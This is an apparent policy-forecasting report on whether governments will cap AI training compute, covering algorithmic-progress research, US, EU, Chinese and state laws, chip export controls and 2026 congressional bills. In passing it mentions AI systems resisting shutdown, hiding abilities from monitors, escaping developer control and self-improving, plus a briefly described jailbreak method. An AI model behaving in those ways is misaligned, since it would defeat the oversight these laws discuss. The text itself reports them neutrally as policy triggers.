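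The other reason is that some improvements save more compute in larger runs. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations. Most saved little, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The researchers attribute 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. If a cap kept runs from growing, developers would stop getting larger savings from such changes.

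But Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most about 1e18 FLOP and extrapolated to 1e23. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Ho points out that models improved over the year before his post without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. If he is right, a cap would gain less time from this effect than Gundlach and colleagues' results imply.

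### Would a cap slow the research itself?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a limit might also slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how strict a limit would have to be to do so. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to estimate the total compute of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer took about 4e19 FLOP, a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute, and ran on eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, although testing some of them still required a lot of hardware.

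Barnett then calculated how many of the 36 innovations could have been developed under two kinds of limit. One caps the total operations that a researcher or company may use in a given period, and the other caps the capacity of their hardware. About half of the innovations would still have been possible with total operations capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, and about the same share with hardware capped at the capacity of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

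Both limits are far stricter than most proposals for limiting single training runs. A ban on runs above 1e27 FLOP would not have affected any of the 36 innovations. However, the compute used to develop new innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need 1e24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps around those levels might slow research.

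Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, which would make the cap less effective. His count also treats every innovation as equally important, while a University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer shows how both findings can be true. Its inventors needed little compute to develop it, but its advantage over older designs was much greater in large runs. Under a strict cap, researchers might have plenty of promising ideas but find it harder to tell which work at scale.

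### What a cap on single runs leaves out

A cap on the main training run would not cover post-training, which can also make a model more capable. Ho cites estimates that individual post-training techniques have often improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Lawmakers could count post-training compute towards the cap, as the EU does for its threshold, but post-training has usually required much less compute than pretraining, so a model just under the cap could still improve a great deal.

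A cap on training also does not restrict inference scaling, in which developers get better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Distributed training, in which several sites train one model, does not change the total compute, so a cap still applies. But it makes large runs harder for officials to notice if they look for large data centres.

Recursive self-improvement could also undermine a cap. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a version that relies on better software alone. This could very quickly make a seemingly adequate cap useless. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent such rapid acceleration, though he does not rule it out.

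### Ways to keep a limit useful

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. To keep blocking the same capability, they would have to divide the cap each year by the factor by which the compute needed for that capability had fallen. At a factor of 3, a cap of 1e25 FLOP would fall to 3.7e23 after three years. At a factor of 10, it would fall to 1e22, the level at which MIRI's proposal starts to require approval. Governments would also have to choose a rate of decline when the best estimates differ by a factor of 20 or more.

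A government could also restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks some such restrictions would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. He would ideally limit them to research that increases general capabilities. Relatively few people can advance the frontier of AI research, so a government could keep track of them and interview them about their work. Monitoring them would fail if they moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems could do the research without them. It would also be much more intrusive than a rule about data centres.

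Both measures are easier if governments adopt them early, because dangerous models would still need a lot of compute and most of the hardware is in a few large data centres. Even a cap that later stopped working could give governments and safety researchers a few years to prepare.

### Could the chance to restrain AI expire?

Barnett's main argument in *The Closing Window* is that governments may decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the ability to do so. He considers 15 developments that could make restraint harder, assuming that it would take the form of an international agreement with a training cap, monitored chips and limits on research. He rates five of them almost impossible to reverse:

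- continued algorithmic progress
- new AI methods and inference scaling
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI systems that can operate and spread without human help

He defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, including models that could help build a more dangerous one or that somebody could modify to cause a catastrophe.

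These developments are hard to reverse because knowledge and software are easy to copy. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody can reliably prove that every copy of a model is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and monitor far more hardware.

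Barnett rates six other developments as hard to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where governments cannot track them and society's growing dependence on AI. He considers the remaining four reversible, three of which are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and weak enforcement. A change in politics could therefore remove several of the obstacles but could not undo the technical developments.

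He gives no dates or probabilities, and says there are no clear points of no return. The ratings are his own judgement, and his employer, MIRI, favours such restraint. His argument about copying is strong, but how soon a cap would become useless depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody has measured well.

The argument matters for a forecast with a distant deadline because it affects the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose, as an invented example, that the hazard rate for a compute cap is 3% a year. The probability of a cap at some point in the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 is then about 52%. If the rate falls to 0.5% after 2032 because governments no longer think a cap would work, the probability is about 24%. A later deadline never lowers the probability, but on Barnett's view the later years may add little.

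The chance each year that governments adopt a cap could also rise, since more capable AI might cause accidents or frighten voters. Governments might also adopt a cap when it would no longer be effective, perhaps because they did not realise this or wanted to be seen to act. A forecaster could reasonably think that a cap is likely to become law by 2050 but unlikely to prevent the development of dangerous models.

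## What have governments done so far?

By December 2026, no government had capped the compute that its own developers may use for training. Laws that set a training-compute threshold only impose obligations on developers that exceed it. The United States has gone further with Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips.

### The first American threshold

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 1e26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

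The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. It did not require companies to ask permission to train AI models.

The Commerce Department then had to write detailed regulations. In 2024 it proposed requiring quarterly reports on any large training run that a company planned for the next six months, and separately proposed the customer checks for cloud companies. It had finalised neither proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. A month later, Grok 3 became the first model known to exceed the threshold.

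Federal policy has stayed largely voluntary since then, including after Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. *United States*, Tam's guide for AI developers, cites a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations as an example of the voluntary approach. Several bills in Congress would impose mandatory duties, but none had become law by early December.

### State laws

California came close to a much stricter law than the federal order. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 1e26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before starting such a run, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 1047 would also have imposed a duty, since a developer who had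 met the requirements for training could have started without anyone's consent.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because of its compute threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of using compute as a proxy for danger, though covering smaller models too would have burdened many more developers.

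A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 1e26 operations and counts post-training compute towards it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Unlike the earlier bill, SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require a shutdown mechanism before training.

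New York's RAISE Act became milder after the legislature passed it. The original version, passed in June 2025, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that amendments bring it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and reduced the maximum fine to $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

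AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these two laws with a third, in Illinois, and describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits from 2028. It also has a revenue threshold. Revenue is easier to check than training compute, and better algorithms do not make a revenue threshold obsolete. But a well-funded laboratory with no product yet could train a very large model and stay below the threshold. California's law has a similar gap because its heavier duties also depend on revenue.

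### What the EU's powers cover

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. Unless it successfully argues that its model is not dangerous despite the compute, it has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

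These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it.

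None of these powers lets the Commission forbid a training run. The act generally excludes research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore train a model with 1e27 FLOP in the United States without the Commission's approval, as long as it kept the model out of Europe. The EU's influence on training is commercial, because a company that expected to lose its European customers would have less reason to pay for the run.

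### South Korea, China and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and attaches safety duties to models trained with at least 1e26 FLOP.

China mostly regulates AI when companies offer it to the public. Under measures from 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures set no compute threshold, and they exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, to help domestic chipmakers. Where companies could not replace those chips, the policy left Chinese developers with less compute, so it was arguably an indirect limit.

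Britain has no law specific to frontier models. In 2024 the government said it would pass a law covering developers of the most powerful models, but it has not yet done so. Meanwhile, its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies.

### Chip controls on China

American chip export controls are the clearest case of a government limiting training compute, although they limit foreign developers rather than American ones. Since October 2022, exporters have typically needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to sell advanced AI chips to China.

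The first version covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

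An H100's TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16), above the 4,800 at which the main control starts. The 2023 rules also require a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that this requirement still applied.

By then the Trump administration had relaxed the rules for sales to China itself. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence for any of these chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some of them, including Nvidia's H200, which has about the same peak speed as the H100.

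One condition caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register. The cap therefore rises with American demand. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers (an invented figure), it could ship up to 500,000 to China. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could match Grok 4's training compute in about a month. The cap preserves an American lead but does not stop Chinese training runs from growing.

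### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before he left office, Biden extended the controls to most of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained largely cut off. Every other country received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota by signing a security agreement with the United States. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and companies that met strict security standards had separate allowances.

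The quotas would have allowed large training runs. If a country had used 50,000 H100s to train one model at 40% utilisation, it would have reached 1e26 FLOP in 59 days and Grok 4's training compute in under ten months. However, the country's universities, companies and government would also have needed those chips.

The rule restricted American cloud companies too. To get general permission to build abroad, a company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. These percentages limited where companies could put their chips but not how many they could own.

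The other main part of the rule concerned model weights, the parameters of a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 1e26 operations or more, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and allied countries. Training such a model inside the United States required no licence. The rule also exempted weights that developers had published and closed models weaker than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models as open ones improved.

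Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the official responsible, called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in the BIS announcement. Chip companies and foreign governments had objected strongly to it. The administration also argued that the rule insulted dozens of friendly countries by placing them in a second tier.

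The law firm O'Melveny noted at the time that the older controls on China remained in effect. The Diffusion Rule itself remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Pillsbury reports that this confused exporters and led Senator Elizabeth Warren to ask the GAO whether the announcement legally counted as a rule.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries because the controls covered hardware sales more clearly than access to hardware. In the Hindustan Times article *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk gives the example of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model developed by Moonshot. According to the White House, Moonshot trained the model on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand.

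In November 2026 BIS restricted such rentals. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Fedasiuk thinks the affair made officials much more willing to act.

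Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or in other countries under an arms embargo. Data centres count as one if they share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems like those of online shops. It also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

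The threshold is low, at about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than a year to reach 1e25 FLOP and over ten years to reach 1e26. They could still match DeepSeek-V3's training compute, about 3.3e24 FLOP by the usual formula, in about four months. A Chinese developer could try to combine several unlinked sites, but training one model across them would link them.

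Of the measures in force, US export controls on chips to China most resemble a capacity limit combined with a licensing rule. They limit training only indirectly, because the licence covers the hardware and nobody needs permission to start a training run. Chinese developers can also use chips they already own, chips made in China, and any chips BIS approves for sale.

A court might not uphold all of the new rule. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed that bill. Fedasiuk says that the Commerce Department considered such a measure in the mid-2000s, but that its lawyers concluded the department lacked the authority. The new rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion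 Rule, including the control on model weights.

### Two Anthropic models go offline

The American government has used export-control law once to restrict an American company's finished models. In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had made available to only a few customers because of its hacking abilities.

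On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive that cited national security authorities. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was probably this broad because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if the technology never leaves the country.

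CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone to be sure of complying, but its other models remained available. AI companies do not normally know their users' nationalities, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they now needed to check.

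Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safety controls. It said the government had described only one method, and only verbally. The method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same and that defenders used this ability every day. It added that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that releases of new frontier models would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company.

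The government never tested that argument in court, because it reversed the order within three weeks. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI had meanwhile postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but objected to the government choosing his customers.

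The Associated Press's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The order did not limit training under any of the three definitions, because it had no compute threshold and did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

The episode shows that an administration opposed to most AI regulation could remove a leading model from the market in a few hours, without a new law. Officials might find it harder to use export-control law to stop a training run, because that law governs what reaches foreigners, and a company could argue that a run by American staff in an American data centre exports nothing.

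### Data-centre construction

In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. This limits computing power indirectly, because a new site without a grid connection cannot run its chips unless it generates its own power.

At the federal level, by contrast, Trump signed a law on 3 December to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, which his administration expects to allow more data centres. According to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026), the law shortens the time for environmental challenges and limits who can sue. It also requires new data centres to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power sources. This requirement could make some sites more expensive, but the law as a whole is likely to increase computing capacity.

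### How the rules have fared

The table covers measures aimed at models, their developers or chips. The labels "duty" and "indirect" come from the four kinds of rule set out at the start.

| Act | Date | Trigger | Requirement | Kind | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls on China | October 2022 | Chip performance | Export licence | Indirect | In force, often amended |
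| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Public services | Security assessment, registration | Duty | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 1e26 operations | Reports to government | Duty | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 1e25 FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction | Duty | In force |
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | 1e26 operations and $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown mechanism | Duty | Vetoed |
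| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Chip quotas; weights of models from 1e26 | Export licence | Indirect | Never enforced, mostly repealed |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1e26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, incident reports | Duty | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Duty | Weakened; starts January 2027 |
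| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 1e26 FLOP | Safety measures | Duty | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Revenue | Safety framework, yearly audits from 2028 | Duty | Enacted |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Two named models | No access for foreigners | None of the four | Lifted after 18 days |
| US rule on rented chips | November 2026 | 12 million TPP | Export licence | Indirect | In force |

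Seven of these measures have a clear training-compute trigger. Governments revoked, vetoed or abandoned three of them (Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule) and weakened the RAISE Act before it could take effect. The other three are in force. Three failures in seven is too rough a figure to use as a base rate, because the cases are few and not independent. The Biden administration issued the executive order and the Diffusion Rule, and Trump ended both within four months of taking office.

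The measures that survived are also milder. California passed a law by dropping the strictest parts of SB 1047, and New York did much the same. Even SB 1047 would have let developers train models of any size, so a cap on training compute would probably meet stronger opposition than any of these rules did.

Chip controls have lasted longer, though their strictness has varied. Both Biden and Trump have supported them in some form. But the controls restrict a rival, and their cost to American companies is mainly lost sales, so their survival is weak evidence that the United States would limit its own developers.

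If a president adopted a cap by executive order, a successor could revoke it on their first day in office, as happened with Executive Order 14110. A government is therefore more likely to adopt a cap at some point before 2030 than to have one in force when 2030 begins.

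## Is the United States moving towards a limit?

A cap that Congress enacted would be harder to undo than an executive order, because only another act of Congress could repeal it. Members of both parties proposed federal AI laws in 2026, but going by the bill texts and the sponsors' summaries, none of the main proposals sets a maximum amount of training compute. One would let the government stop training through emergency orders against individual developers, and another would let it do so through a general pause on advanced AI.

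### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Of the two, only the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has substantial Republican support. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July with four colleagues, according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026).

The bill covers models trained with more than 1e26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards that total. Developers of these models that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Those with $10 billion in spending and over $5 billion in revenue would have to let a licensed outside body assess them continuously. None of these requirements would restrict the size of a training run.

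The bill's emergency power goes further and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping somebody make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

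The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes two stages of orders under the bill. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger was too close. It would last up to 45 days, and no court could review it before a final order unless the company raised a constitutional objection. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for ten years.

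A run of 1e27 FLOP on 500,000 H100s takes 59 days, and the two orders could together delay it by four and a half months. The company could not get around a suspension by training a replacement on the suspended model's outputs, since an order would normally cover the replacement too. If the Secretary restricted the run instead of suspending it, the order could presumably cap the run's compute, but that cap would apply to only one model at one company.

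It is less clear whether an order could apply to a training run that had only just begun. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 1e26 operations, so a company might argue that a partly trained model below that level does not qualify. A site like Colossus 2 could pass that level in about two days, so the argument would not help a company there for long.

The bill would also take some power away from the government. Its procedure would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June might be unenforceable unless the government could show that the order had another basis. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms are likely to make smaller training runs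 more dangerous over time.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and had seen no further action by September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has since started to rewrite the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement and let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

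### Proposals aimed at finished models

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. It covers systems built with computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that is about 7e25 FLOP, and this FLOP threshold will rise as computing gets cheaper.

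Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could intervene only after an incident. Incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding an ability from its monitors, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary could then order a proportionate response, such as cutting off users or turning the system off. The listed responses do not include stopping a training run, though the list is not exhaustive. The bill applies only to companies that offer the system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a new model that a company kept to itself would probably not be covered.

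Senate majority leader John Thune, a Republican, negotiated with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a draft that would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators also discussed a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release, but Reuters describes no power for officials to stop training.

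On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce the bill within a week. Less than three weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators would do so before the election.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which uses the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. But the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. No other agency could suspend a model's development or use.

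Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model's release or use, according to Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes letting regulators block training as well. Baker Botts also notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A judge could act on the risk of a future disaster on that scale, but would have no precedent for deciding how likely it must be.

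An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy advanced systems until they met its criteria, PYMNTS reports. Because the bill would license deployment rather than training, a company could still train a model, but with no assurance that it could ever sell it.

### Bans and moratoriums

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, want to permanently ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Companies that tried to evade the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

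The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no compute figure. For example, a system could qualify by matching human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or by being able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. The first test could apply to existing models. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If a court agreed with him, the law might require the destruction of a model that customers were already using.

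The pause would be the strongest restriction on training in any of these proposals. It would be a temporary compute cap if the law defined advanced AI by the compute used to train it, such as "more than 1e26 FLOP". If the law defined advanced AI by ability, the pause would stop the same companies but would not be a compute cap. The review process that followed could well become a licensing rule.

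Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in both houses in September. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored it, plans another bill that would also regulate capability rather than compute, by prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist.

Sanders had earlier proposed limiting computing power indirectly, by restricting data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he drafted in March and announced with the New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It would also forbid companies to upgrade existing sites, so they could not install faster chips there instead.

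The indirect limit most likely to pass would restrict China's access to American AI chips. Lawmakers want to add chip export rules to the defence bill that Congress normally passes every year. Under one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, China could never buy the best American AI chips or use them remotely. Lau and colleagues report that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, support adding chip restrictions.

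The table shows where the proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Could it stop a training run? | Trigger | Who decides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for 45 days and then 90 days at a time | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Introduced in the House; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not expressly | An incident | Homeland Security Secretary | Introduced in the House |
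| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | No, only a release | A model the government considers unsafe | Government and federal courts | Draft; talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Apparently not | Imminent risk from three causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | No, only deployment | Failure to meet test criteria | Department of Energy | Introduced |
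| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, all advanced development | Passage of the law | Congress, then a new agency | Introduced in both houses |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | No, but it would restrict new capacity | Passage of the law | Congress | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No, but China would get fewer chips | A sale or rental to China | Congress | Proposed for the defence bill |

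Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Trump's position and the voluntary accord

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he also wondered why business leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. He said existing law gave the government adequate tools, and Reuters took this as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

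He has still allowed some oversight. His Executive Order 14409, from June, set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to a new frontier model up to 30 days before release. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the White House nearly issued the order in May but withdrew it for fear of blocking innovation, and the final version shortened the review period from 90 days. The government decides which models the framework covers by testing their capabilities on a secret benchmark, rather than by measuring their training compute.

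On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the signatories as Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord relies on internal and outside auditors to assess safety and leaves room for later regulation. Trump calls this approach "self-policing". A promise of audits does not limit the size of a training run, and a company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty.

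After the midterm elections he sounded more flexible. WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* reports that he told Politico he did not want to spend two years "vetoing everything", though he threatened to use the veto if necessary. He might find it easier to sign a bill about catastrophic risk that Republicans had helped to write than one that paused development, which he has said would ruin the industry.

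### Company leaders and their critics

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei's call for slower progress. Some of them had made similar statements before, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office collected several in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* to support its own bill. In January Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would also pause. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

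A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so executives can sincerely want a slower industry while training as fast as they can. A federal law could solve this problem among American companies. But it could not meet the condition about other countries, so an executive who insists on that condition could support pacing in general and still oppose any particular American cap.

Some opponents think the calls are self-interested. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. Anthropic's draft gives the charge some support, because Anthropic helped write a law that it would be subject to and set a high bar for government action. But according to Baker Botts, the framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models that each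 year earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on research. Such rules would cost small competitors nothing unless they grew to that size.

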